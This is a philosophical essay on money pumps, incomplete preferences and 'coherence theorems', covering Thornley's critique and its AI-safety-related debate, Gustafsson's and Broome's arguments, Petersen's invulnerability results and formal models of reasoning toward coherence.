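Suppose the collector has the egg. A dealer will offer to swap it for the album and, if she accepts, will offer to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. She knows all this in advance. She may accept the first offer because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and the second because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. She would then have the egg less a dollar, when she could have kept the egg and lost nothing.

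Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Unlike the best pumps against cyclic preferences, it does not force the collector to lose anything, because she could refuse either offer without going against any preference. If she refuses the second, the dealer has merely exchanged an album for an egg.

### Thornley's search for a theorem

Thornley disputes the claim, which he finds throughout writing on AI safety, that there are "coherence theorems". He defines these as theorems stating that unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. He calls a strategy dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. People combine these theorems with the premise that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that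 we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and found that none of them fits the definition.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms are representable as maximising expected utility | Any mention of loss |
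| Dutch book theorems | Credences that violate the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities | Loss and preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

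The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects expected utility with dominated strategies, but it doesn't apply to the collector. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an absence of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity.

Gustafsson's money pumps connect the axioms with loss, but Thornley objects that their conclusions are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about choice that one can reasonably deny. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also presuppose completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, they fail too.

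Thornley thinks it does fail, because an agent can adopt a simple policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the collector gives up the egg for the album, she will then refuse to swap the album for the egg less a dollar, because she has already turned down the egg at no charge, which she prefers. She avoids the loss without coming to prefer the album to anything.

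The policy also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she turns down A in order to choose later between C and D. She would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If C is worse than A, the policy requires her to take D. That would go against her preferences only if she preferred C to D. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than A, and she would not have turned A down.

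John Wentworth had earlier suggested a different policy, on which an agent accepts a trade only if it prefers what it would get to what it has. The collector would then refuse the album and keep her egg. But if the dealer's second offer is the egg *plus* a dollar, refusing the album means she misses the chance to get something she prefers to the egg. Thornley's policy, read literally, doesn't forbid this either, because she has not turned anything down before the first offer. To avoid it, she also has to look ahead and see that keeping the egg would mean missing that chance.

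A reader of Thornley's post found another problem. Suppose someone refuses to sell a lottery ticket for $50 because it has a 90 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the ticket loses. If a friend then offers $49 for the losing ticket as a souvenir, the policy forbids accepting, since $49 is worse than the $50 they turned down. Thornley therefore restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

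### Gustafsson's pump that does force a loss

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump proves little, and he uses it as a step towards a better one. He argues that the collector should not have given up the egg in the first place:

1. Making both exchanges is irrational.
2. If someone's beliefs and preferences are rational but a sequence of their choices is not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
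3. The second exchange is not irrational, because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, and only what can still happen matters.
4. So the first exchange is irrational if she goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact do later.
6. So the first exchange is irrational even if she would then keep the album.

So she should be cautious and never exchange an option for a choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't give her anything she prefers. This protects her from the simple pump. But a dealer can exploit her caution by making four offers and stopping as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for nothing.

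| Offer | What she has if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 |
| 3 | Album |
| 4 | Album, less $1 |

She might accept the fourth offer or keep the egg. If she refuses the third offer, she could therefore end up with the album less $1, and can't end up with anything she prefers to the album, so, being cautious, she accepts it. The second offer then amounts to a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might take either. If she refuses the first offer, she could therefore end up with the egg less $2, and can't end up with anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so she accepts it and pays the dollar.

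Thornley's policy also stops this money pump. After refusing the album, the collector would not accept the album less a dollar, and after refusing to pay $1 for the egg, she would not pay $2. She can refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with the album or the egg at no cost.

The caution itself is hard to accept. Another commenter on Thornley's post imagines someone with no preference between apples and bananas. It would be odd if this person had to take a banana now because waiting would mean choosing between an apple and a slightly worse banana. They could wait and take the apple. Gustafsson's argument assumes nothing about what people expect, so his conclusion applies even to those who are certain that they would choose well later, which makes it less plausible. If the collector knows that she will keep the album, the first exchange replaces the egg with something she doesn't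 consider worse.

So one of Gustafsson's steps is probably false. Rabinowicz rejects the second. He imagines someone undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album first and the other with it last. Each exchange is acceptable on one of the rankings, but the two exchanges together are acceptable on neither. Gustafsson replies that if the sequence is irrational but neither exchange is, nothing at any moment can guide the person away from completing it.

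If rationality requires people to follow Thornley's policy, the policy conflicts with the third step. Gustafsson concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they preferred not to, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan. The collector's reason for avoiding the album less a dollar was that she could have the album for nothing. By the time she considers the fourth offer she no longer can, and Gustafsson regards that lost opportunity as a sunk cost.

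This reply is less effective against Thornley, who asks what agents will do. An agent that follows the policy avoids loss whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy.

### Broome on incommensurable values

Whether people must keep to an earlier decision is also central to how Broome treats incommensurable values. When values are incommensurable, no reason settles which option is right. The collector may think the egg's beauty and the album's memories are incommensurable, and so be free to choose either. But if she is equally free at every step, she can trade the egg for the album and then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back.

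Broome's answer relies on his requirement that a person either act on an intention or repudiate it. Suppose she acquires the album intending to keep it and then drifts into accepting the second offer. Her mistake is that she has neither acted on her intention nor repudiated it. Like Thornley's policy, this explanation leaves her preferences incomplete.

But Broome lets people repudiate an intention for no reason. The collector could repudiate her intention to keep the album and accept the egg less a dollar. She would satisfy Broome's requirement and still lose a dollar. She might also make the first exchange without intending anything about the second, so she would have nothing to repudiate. Thornley's policy forbids the second exchange in both cases. But it lets her exchange the album for the egg plus a dollar, which Broome's requirement forbids as long as she intends to keep the album.

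She would be better protected if, as Bratman holds, a planner needs a special reason to give up a plan, because the chance to have a slightly worse egg is hardly one. So keeping to an earlier intention can give people the same protection as Thornley's policy, but only if they form the right intentions and can't drop them as freely as Broome allows.

### Is the dispute verbal?

In the online discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Habryka called Thornley's title "just straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems exist and concern agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. He compared the post to an essay claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that Arrow's theorem has assumptions one can reject.

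Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorem" however they like. If it covers any result that derives one property of an agent from others, then coherence theorems exist, but they don't show that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to lose something. The complaint about the title is a dispute about words, but Thornley seems to be right on the substantive point that no one has proved that premise.

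Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of coherence arguments, tried to supply the missing proof in a comment. He argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a dealer can exchange them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. The agent's preferences must therefore be complete, and the complete class theorem supplies the remaining step. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse some of these exchanges. Yudkowsky objected that one could equally well "refute" the theorem with a rock, which has no preferences and so never loses by its own standards. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. The agent he has in mind has many preferences, including one for A over A−, but also some gaps. Yudkowsky still wanted a concrete example of such an agent acting powerfully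 in the world. That is a fair demand if the question is what capable agents will be like, but a single agent with incomplete preferences that is not liable to loss is enough to disprove the claim that all such agents are.

### Does the policy complete the agent's preferences?

Once the collector has turned down the album for the egg, Thornley's policy stops her from ever choosing the album minus a dollar over the egg. To an observer, she seems to prefer the egg to the slightly worse album. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested that after enough such choices, an agent will act as if its preferences were complete, whatever is going on inside it. Others added that decision theory concerns only behaviour, so an agent that acts this way has complete preferences.

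Thornley grants that a sufficiently wide variety of past choices would have this effect, but says that it might take a very long time or never happen. After one refusal, the collector can still lack a preference between the egg and the album, or between the egg and the album plus a dollar. Thornley also argues that an observer could sometimes detect a gap. Once we specify what the agent has preferences about, we can check whether small improvements change its choices.

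In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) studied this worry formally, using agents that follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and rules out any that it considers worse than another, along with any that it considers exactly as good as one it has ruled out. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead in this way never ends up with something worse than it could have had, and extends the result to choices under uncertainty. In place of transitivity, the proofs use the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference.

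Petersen also argues that following the rule doesn't complete the preferences of agents who know what choices they may face. For example, a mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could just as well have set off towards the other.

The rule has some effect when an agent discovers options it had not considered. Suppose the collector gives up the egg for what she takes to be the album, then finds that she can have either the album or the egg less a dollar. The rule requires her to choose the album, although she has no preference between the two. Petersen proves a limit on how much the rule can restrict an agent's choices. If we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes, it will always remain free to choose among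 at least as many options as there are classes.

This condition is hard to meet. The collector can't compare the egg with the album, but if she would prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album, then the egg with the money is comparable with both. We therefore can't sort her options in this way. The guarantee does not cover ordinary cases in which people can't compare two options but could if enough money were added to one of them.

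In a discussion of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the completion of preferences to the start, because the agent picks one of several permissible plans and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a preference. The collector, offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, might take the album today and the egg plus a dollar if she faced the same choice again. Both are partly right, since what she does on a single occasion may fit a complete ranking, and the gap in her preferences shows only in what else she might have done or in how she would respond to small changes in the options.

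### A contract about pizza

Wentworth once agreed that agents with incomplete preferences could be safe from loss. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. John and David share a pizza, and will exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
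| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni.

Suppose they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5. But the contract also gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

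If the second situation were twice as likely as the first, David would give up anchovy too often. The contract could then cancel his veto with a probability of only 1/2. The chance of anchovy would stay at 2/3, and the 1/3 chance of mushroom would become a 1/3 chance of pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to commit to more complete preferences.

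Thornley replied in a comment on *Why not subagents* that their argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension here, since John and David ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract. If the pair always thought ahead, they could compare all four plans for the equally likely situations:

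| Plan | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both people do better by accepting both exchanges than by refusing both, so the pair should rule out refusing both. None of the other three plans is better for both people than another, so the pair can avoid the loss without having a preference among them. The example shows that a blanket veto is a bad rule, but it doesn't show that the pair needs a complete ranking.

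Avoiding dominated strategies is still a low standard. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If both A and C were free, this person might take C. Now suppose that A costs a penny, while C is free but can later be swapped for B for a penny, and B for A for another penny. The person foresees that taking C would lead to A at a cost of two pence, so they always pay one penny for A at the start. In effect, they pay to avoid further options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, although the person never ends up with anything worse than another available result. If he is right, transitivity may be a requirement of rationality even where people who violate it can't be money-pumped.

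### Representing an incomplete agent

A single utility function can't represent John and David as a pair, but their two functions together can. The pair prefers one pizza to another when both functions rank it higher, and has a gap between two pizzas when the functions disagree. Mandler (2025) explains in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that one person's preferences can also be incomplete, when that person thinks several utility functions are reasonable guides to a decision and the functions conflict.

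Credences can also produce gaps in preferences. Suppose someone's evidence about tomorrow's weather supports any credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.7. In Truman Bewley's model, this person is represented by the set of all these credences, and one option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high on *every* credence in the set. If the person values money in proportion to its amount, they prefer a bet that pays $1 if it rains to any amount under $0.40, and prefer any amount over $0.70 to the bet. They have no preference between the bet and amounts in between.

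Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a standard theory of expected utility. The preferences then correspond to a set of expected utility functions, in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world, as it did for the neighbour who enjoyed concerts more on wet days. At least one member of the set must be an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function. To ensure that the whole representation consists of such pairs, Nau has to strengthen the axiom that the value of prizes does not depend on the state. Petersen's results use a similar theorem by Richard Bradley, which represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of pairs of probabilities and desirabilities.

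Preferences become complete, but are no longer transitive, if one option counts as at least as good as another whenever *some* credence in the set supports that ranking. Economists call these "justifiable" preferences. In the rain example, $0.50 is at least as good as the bet on the credence of 0.4, and the bet is at least as good as $0.60 on the credence of 0.7, but $0.50 is not at least as good as $0.60.

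Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study preferences between these extremes. They imagine that a person has several "selves", each with its own set of credences. The person considers f at least as good as g if at least one self finds that f does at least as well on all its credences:

f ≿ g if and only if max over selves [min over that self's credences (EU(f) − EU(g))] ≥ 0

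There is also a reversed test, which f passes if every self has at least one credence on which f does as well as g. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that preferences of this general kind are complete exactly when we can represent them with a rule on which passing either test is enough. They also consider a weak form of transitivity: if a sure prize is at least as good as a gamble, and the gamble is at least as good as a second sure prize, then the first prize is at least as good as the second. These preferences satisfy this condition exactly when we can represent them with a rule that requires f to pass both tests.

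Preferences that meet both conditions correspond to the average of the two tests. In the rain example, with a single self, the bet's advantage over $0.50 is −0.10 on the lowest credence and 0.20 on the highest. The average is 0.05, so the person prefers the bet. Against $0.60 the average is −0.05, so they prefer the money. They choose as someone with a credence of 0.55 would, and so maximise expected utility. When there are more than two possible states of the world, however, averaging can violate full transitivity. A person can then have a preference or be indifferent in every case, rank all sure prizes consistently, and still not maximise expected utility.

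## Whether an agent can reason its way to coherence

Suppose that rationality does require transitive preferences, and that a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam but has never compared Cardiff with Amsterdam. Transitivity requires her to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, and she lacks that preference. It might just come to her, but in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), Broome asks whether she could reach it by reasoning, which is something people do deliberately.

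Decision theorists rarely ask whether agents can reason their way to coherence. Yet they often present the axioms as standards that people ought to meet. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) point out in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* that this seems to assume that people can meet them, presumably by reasoning.

### Reasoning about the requirement

The traveller could start from a belief about what rationality requires. She might think, "Rationality requires me to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam if I prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. I have those two preferences. So I shall prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam." This is second-order reasoning, meaning it is about her own attitudes.

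Her conclusion doesn't follow if the requirement has wide scope, because she could also comply by dropping one of her existing preferences. If she decides to keep both, her reasoning has only produced an intention to have a new preference, and she still has to get from that intention to the preference itself.

Broome doubts that people can generally acquire a belief or preference by intending to have it. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it is raining, can't come to believe that the snow will melt just by intending to believe it. Ordinary preferences, which are a matter of wanting one thing more than another, are no easier to produce this way. A person who intends to want broccoli more than chocolate will probably still want the chocolate more.

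Second-order reasoning is more likely to work for broad preferences, which are dispositions to choose. Some of these are intentions, and people can form intentions by deciding. The traveller could decide to pick Cardiff whenever she has to choose between Cardiff and Amsterdam. This would settle what she will do, but she might still not know which city she would rather visit.

People can also change their attitudes indirectly. Broome mentions hiring a hypnotist or, in science fiction, taking a pill. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020) gives the more everyday example of someone who browses in an expensive department store and starts to want luxury goods. But these people have arranged for something to change their attitudes rather than reasoned their way to new ones.

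Accepting a coherence requirement doesn't give a person a way to satisfy it by reasoning. On Broome's account, people reason by following rules that seem right to them, though they need not be aware of the rules. A person could believe that a rule would make their preferences transitive without the rule seeming right to them, much as a student may accept that a formula gives the right answers without seeing why any step follows.

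### Reasoning with the attitudes themselves

When people reason, they usually think about the contents of their attitudes rather than the attitudes themselves. Someone who thinks "It is raining, and if it is raining the snow will melt, so the snow will melt" acquires a new belief by thinking about the weather. Broome calls this first-order reasoning and notes that a child can do it without having the concept of a belief.

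A person can reason to an intention in the same way. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, give the example of someone who thinks that the law requires them to pay taxes and concludes "So, I shall pay taxes." The word "shall" marks the conclusion as an intention instead of a belief. Broome, who credits the point to Jonathan Dancy, observes that English can also mark preferences, with the word "rather". The traveller could reason:

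Rather Cardiff than Bangkok.
Rather Bangkok than Amsterdam.
So, rather Cardiff than Amsterdam.

If this works, she acquires the preference itself, without first having to intend to acquire it.

Broome doubts whether this is a separate kind of reasoning. Perhaps "rather Cardiff than Bangkok" just expresses the belief that Cardiff is better. The traveller would then be doing ordinary reasoning with beliefs, concluding that Cardiff is better than Amsterdam because Cardiff is better than Bangkok and Bangkok is better than Amsterdam. Broome leans towards thinking that preferences are beliefs about what is better. If they are comparative desires instead, it is harder to see how one could follow from two others.

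McHugh and Way's *Broome on Reasoning* offers a way to connect preferences with betterness without identifying the two. They suggest that reasoning is correct if, other things equal, it leads from correct attitudes to a correct attitude, and the reasoner is in a position to be sensitive to this. The second condition rules out jumping from the axioms of arithmetic to a distant theorem, even one that follows from them. If preferring one thing to another is correct just when the first is better, the traveller's reasoning is correct because "better than" is transitive. Humeans can't accept this explanation if they think no single preference is correct or incorrect. But they can agree that the step from two preferences to a third seems right to most people, which is enough for it to count as reasoning in Broome's sense.

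### A formal model

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden ask what people could achieve by reasoning with any rules, and leave open which reasoning is correct. They model a mind as a set C of attitudes, which may include beliefs, intentions and preferences. A theory of rationality specifies which of these sets are fully rational. A set is *consistent* if it is fully rational or if adding attitudes could make it so. The traveller's preferences are consistent because adding one more would make them fully rational.

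A reasoning rule is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of premise attitudes and c is a conclusion attitude. If a person's set of attitudes C contains everything in P, the person adds c, giving C ∪ {c}. Otherwise C stays the same. The person keeps applying rules until none of them adds anything new. A system of rules *achieves* a requirement if people who use it end up satisfying the requirement, whatever attitudes they start with.

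Most of the familiar requirements take one of three forms. A consistency requirement forbids having all the attitudes in a given set. A completeness requirement requires having at least one of them. A closedness requirement requires anyone who has certain attitudes to have a particular further one.

| Form | Requirements on preferences | Requirements on beliefs and intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No cycles; not preferring A to B and also B to A; not preferring A to B while being indifferent between them | No contradictory beliefs; no conflicting intentions |
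| Completeness | For any two options, preferring one or being indifferent | Believing either p or not-p (if rationality requires this) |
| Closedness | Transitivity; the sure-thing principle | Believing q if one believes p and "if p then q"; enkrasia; means-end coherence |

Transitivity and the ban on cycles are in different rows, although people often treat them as the same requirement. The traveller who has never compared Cardiff with Amsterdam violates transitivity but has no cycle. A traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff has a cycle, and has to lose a preference to remove it.

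Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom resembles transitivity in form, since it requires anyone who prefers A to B to have the matching preference between mixtures. Their continuity axiom requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to be indifferent between B and *at least one* of the many mixtures of A and C. This fits none of the three forms, and Dietrich and colleagues call this kind of requirement "conditional completeness".

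### Three theorems

The first theorem is that, for any theory of rationality, some system of rules achieves all the theory's closedness requirements and never makes a consistent person inconsistent. The system contains the rule (P, c) whenever the theory requires people who have the attitudes in P to have c. Anyone who follows all these rules will satisfy the closedness requirements. The rules also preserve consistency, because a consistent person's attitudes are part of some fully rational set. That set already contains every conclusion that the rules could produce from it, so the person never adds anything outside it.

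This system has an enormous number of rules, but people can manage with far fewer if they take more steps. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Oslo can reach a preference for Cardiff over Oslo by applying the transitivity rule twice, without needing a special rule.

According to the second theorem, no system of rules achieves any consistency requirement. The proof is that reasoning only adds attitudes, so someone who starts with all the attitudes that the requirement forbids having together will still have them all when they finish.

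Reasoning can make things worse for an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she applies the rule for transitivity to the first two preferences, she comes to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam while still preferring Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she continues until the rule has nothing to add, her preferences will be transitive, but she will prefer each city to both of the others and even to itself.

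The second theorem, however, concerns only the repair of existing inconsistency. Someone who starts out consistent and uses only the rules from the first theorem will never reason themselves into a cycle. An agent needs some other process only if they start out inconsistent or acquire an inconsistent attitude other than by reasoning, which is how desires and perceptual beliefs often arise.

The third theorem is about completeness. Suppose the traveller who has never compared Amsterdam with Cardiff adopts the rule "always come to prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff", which has no premises. This fills the gap in her preferences, but she already prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, so she now has a cycle. The opposite rule, "always come to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam", would fit her existing preferences but create a cycle for someone who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff.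 A rule of always being indifferent between them would conflict with both people's preferences.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Some system of rules achieves every completeness requirement, but any system that achieves even one will sometimes make a consistent person inconsistent. The system must work even for someone who starts with no attitudes, so it must give that person some particular attitude, such as a preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff. But rules can depend only on attitudes that a person has, not on ones they lack. Everyone who uses the system will therefore acquire the same preference, whatever else they prefer, and for some of them it will create a conflict. The only exceptions are requirements that people can satisfy with an attitude that fits any consistent set of attitudes, such as indifference between Cardiff and Cardiff.

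The traveller doesn't need any of these arbitrary rules, because she can reach a preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam by transitivity. Filling a gap arbitrarily would be sensible only when she can't fill it by transitivity. But a rule with this restriction would have to start from the absence of a preference, and Broome, like Kolodny, denies that anyone can reason from an absence. She could start instead from the belief that she has no preference, but that would be second-order reasoning, and it would work only if people always knew which attitudes they lacked.

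In a later article, *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023) conclude that no system of rules will make everyone fully rational by a given theory unless that theory counts every possible set of attitudes as consistent.

### Gaps and ties

The collector who lacks a preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album can't use transitivity to form one. She prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but she can't infer anything about the album from this. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that if she can't reason her way to any particular ranking, one might doubt that rationality requires her to have one.

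This supports the doubts about completeness, but not decisively. On this model, people can't reason their way out of contradictory beliefs either, but nobody concludes that such beliefs are rational. The difference must be that Linda, who believes both that she is a bank teller and that she isn't, has conflicting attitudes, while the collector merely has too little to reason from.

Some requirements of conditional completeness are much harder to give up. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it stands midway between two identical bales of hay and can't choose. It prefers either bale to starving, so it ought to intend to go to one of them, but it has no reason to pick one over the other. Broome's solution is that reasoning leaves room for choice. The donkey could have one rule that leads to the intention to go left and another to the intention to go right, and apply whichever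 it likes.

But once the agent has applied one rule, nothing stops it from applying the other. It would then intend to go both left and right, and it can't reason its way out of that conflict. Dietrich and Staras describe a way to avoid this. Someone who intends to visit Venice, and thinks that the boat and the train are the only ways to get there and are equally good, can reason to the broad intention to take one or the other. On their account, an automatic process rather than reasoning then settles which one, as when a shopper who intends to buy a bottle of wine takes the first one they see.

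If we count a free choice between conclusions as reasoning, the third theorem no longer holds. Dietrich and colleagues accept that people could then reason their way to complete preferences. The collector could decide to prefer the egg, provided she adopts only one ranking and it fits her other preferences.

Satisfying the continuity axiom takes more than picking one of two bales. Suppose Nadia prefers a front-row seat to a back seat, and a back seat to none. She has to find the exact chance of a front-row seat, with no seat otherwise, that she considers as good as a back seat. Her ranking of the three outcomes doesn't help her find it. She could pick 70 per cent, but she may already prefer the back seat to a 70 per cent chance of the front row.

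### Can people reason their way out of an attitude?

The second theorem depends entirely on the assumption that reasoning only adds attitudes, which also matters for the wide-scope view of enkrasia. Ava, who believes that she ought to extinguish human life, could comply with wide-scope enkrasia by giving up that belief. But if reasoning can't remove a belief, she can reason her way from it to compliance only by forming the terrible intention to do so.

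Broome defends the assumption with the case of someone who believes both p and not-p. This person might conclude "I do not believe p" or "I ought not to believe p", but they could hold either of these further beliefs and still believe p. Broome thinks automatic processes normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs.

Drucker argues in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)* that people can reason their way to losing an attitude. For example, someone finds bear tracks in a shop after a break-in. She thinks that the only bear for miles around lives at the local zoo, and concludes that the intruder was that bear. Then she remembers that the local circus has a bear too, and thinks, "So whatever broke into the store didn't necessarily come from the local zoo." She has given up a belief without adopting the opposite one, and she seems to have done so by reasoning. Drucker holds more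 generally that we can reason to any change of attitude that we can express with the conclusion of an argument that convinces us.

Dietrich and colleagues reply that Drucker includes automatic changes in what he calls reasoning. They say the woman consciously constructs her conclusion, and her old belief then disappears automatically as a result. They want to clearly separate what a person controls from what they don't. They acknowledge that their approach seems to conflict with established formal theories of belief revision, in which people do drop beliefs, but suggest that such theories might describe reasoning and automatic processes together.

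This is partly a dispute about the word "reasoning". Both sides agree that the woman argues with herself and that she loses the belief because of it. Drucker thinks that something important depends on the answer, though. If people could get rid of contradictory beliefs only through automatic processes, he argues, rationality could no more require them to do so than it could require them to digest their food in a certain way. But people can influence automatic processes by reasoning, so the comparison with digestion seems too strong. Dietrich and colleagues describe three ways in which this can happen:

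- Reasoning can undermine an attitude's grounds. For example, a person may come to believe that they ought not to have the attitude, and it then disappears by itself.
- An attitude may need refreshing to survive. Someone who believes that it is raining may stop believing it once they have come to believe that the sun is out.
- Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form consciously, from implicit ones. A new explicit attitude can crowd out an implicit one that conflicts with it.

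None of these ways is certain to work. A person can believe they ought not to be afraid of flying and still be just as afraid as before.

Even if Drucker is right, it doesn't follow that people can reason their way out of incoherence just by noticing it. The woman gives up her belief because she has remembered the circus, which is evidence about where the bear came from. Linda might likewise drop one of her beliefs about her job after looking at her employment contract. But the conflict between her two beliefs doesn't favour dropping either one, so she can't use it as a premise in an argument against one of them in particular.

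### Axioms as advice

In the 1954 book that set out his theory, Savage said that he would mainly use his axioms to "police" his own decisions for consistency. He had already broken one of them in May 1952, when Allais showed him the two pairs of gambles over lunch at a conference in Paris. Savage preferred A, which guarantees a large prize, to B, but he also preferred D, which offers a small chance of a much larger prize, to C. The sure-thing principle rules out this combination.

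He later changed his mind about D, and Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct how. Savage imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prizes. On tickets 12 to 100, C and D both pay nothing. On tickets 1 to 11, C pays the large prize for certain, while D gives a 10-to-1 chance of the much larger one. He asked himself which he would rather have in that case, and found that he preferred the certain prize. He could then reason:

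Assuming the ticket is one of 1 to 11, rather C than D.
Assuming it isn't, just as well C as D.
Maybe it is one of 1 to 11.
So, rather C than D.

This is first-order reasoning that doesn't mention rationality or any axiom. But it left Savage with a preference for C over D as well as his original preference for D over C, and on Broome's account he could not remove the original one by reasoning. Savage wrote elsewhere that when he puts three cyclic preferences side by side, he finds he no longer really has all three. Dietrich and colleagues assume that his preference for D vanished in the same way.

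Someone who offers the axioms as advice can succeed, but must do more than announce them. Telling the traveller with cyclic preferences that rationality forbids cycles gives her nothing to reason with. It may help more to describe her options in a way that prompts new preferences, as the tickets did for Savage, and then rely on a rule that already seems right to her. This would not work on Rhoda, who gives extra weight to a gamble's worst results. She would prefer the gamble to the certain prize if she assumed that the ticket was numbered 1 to 11, but she still prefers A to B overall, so Savage's rule doesn't seem right to her.

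Even when people accept every step, the advice doesn't determine which preference they will give up. Savage illustrated his change of mind with a man buying a car for $2,134.56, who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car. Savage says the man was wrong to want the radio. But the man could also become consistent by deciding that a radio would be worth $93.85 even if he already had the car. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Savage dropped his preference for D because he approved of thinking about the gambles in terms of tickets, and other people may not approve of this.

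The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposes that decision theorists "preach" their classical theories and see whether people want to change their choices once they understand the analysis. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something like this in 1974. They gave Allais's choices to 29 people, and 59 per cent chose as Allais expected. Slovic and Tversky then showed them Savage's argument, which they attributed to a "Dr S", and showed the others an argument for Allais's choices by a "Dr A". Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. The experiment was too small for this difference to mean much, but it provides no evidence that people who understand Savage's argument will generally reason as he did.

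## Whether there is reason to be coherent, for ideal and limited agents

The people who kept their choices after reading Savage's argument could have asked why it mattered whether their choices were consistent. That is a fair question if, as Broome thinks, rationality is something other than responding correctly to reasons. If rationality were just that, they would have been asking for a reason to do what they already had most reason to do, which nobody needs.

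### Rationality and the mind

In an example of Broome's, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, though she has no idea that it does. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational if she eats it. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, gives a general argument of this kind:

1. How rational people are depends only on their minds.
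2. Whether people do everything they ought to do does not depend only on their minds.
3. So being rational is not the same as responding correctly to one's reasons.

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord reply that only the reasons available to a person count. Nothing in Lois's evidence suggests salmonella, so her available reasons may support eating the fish.

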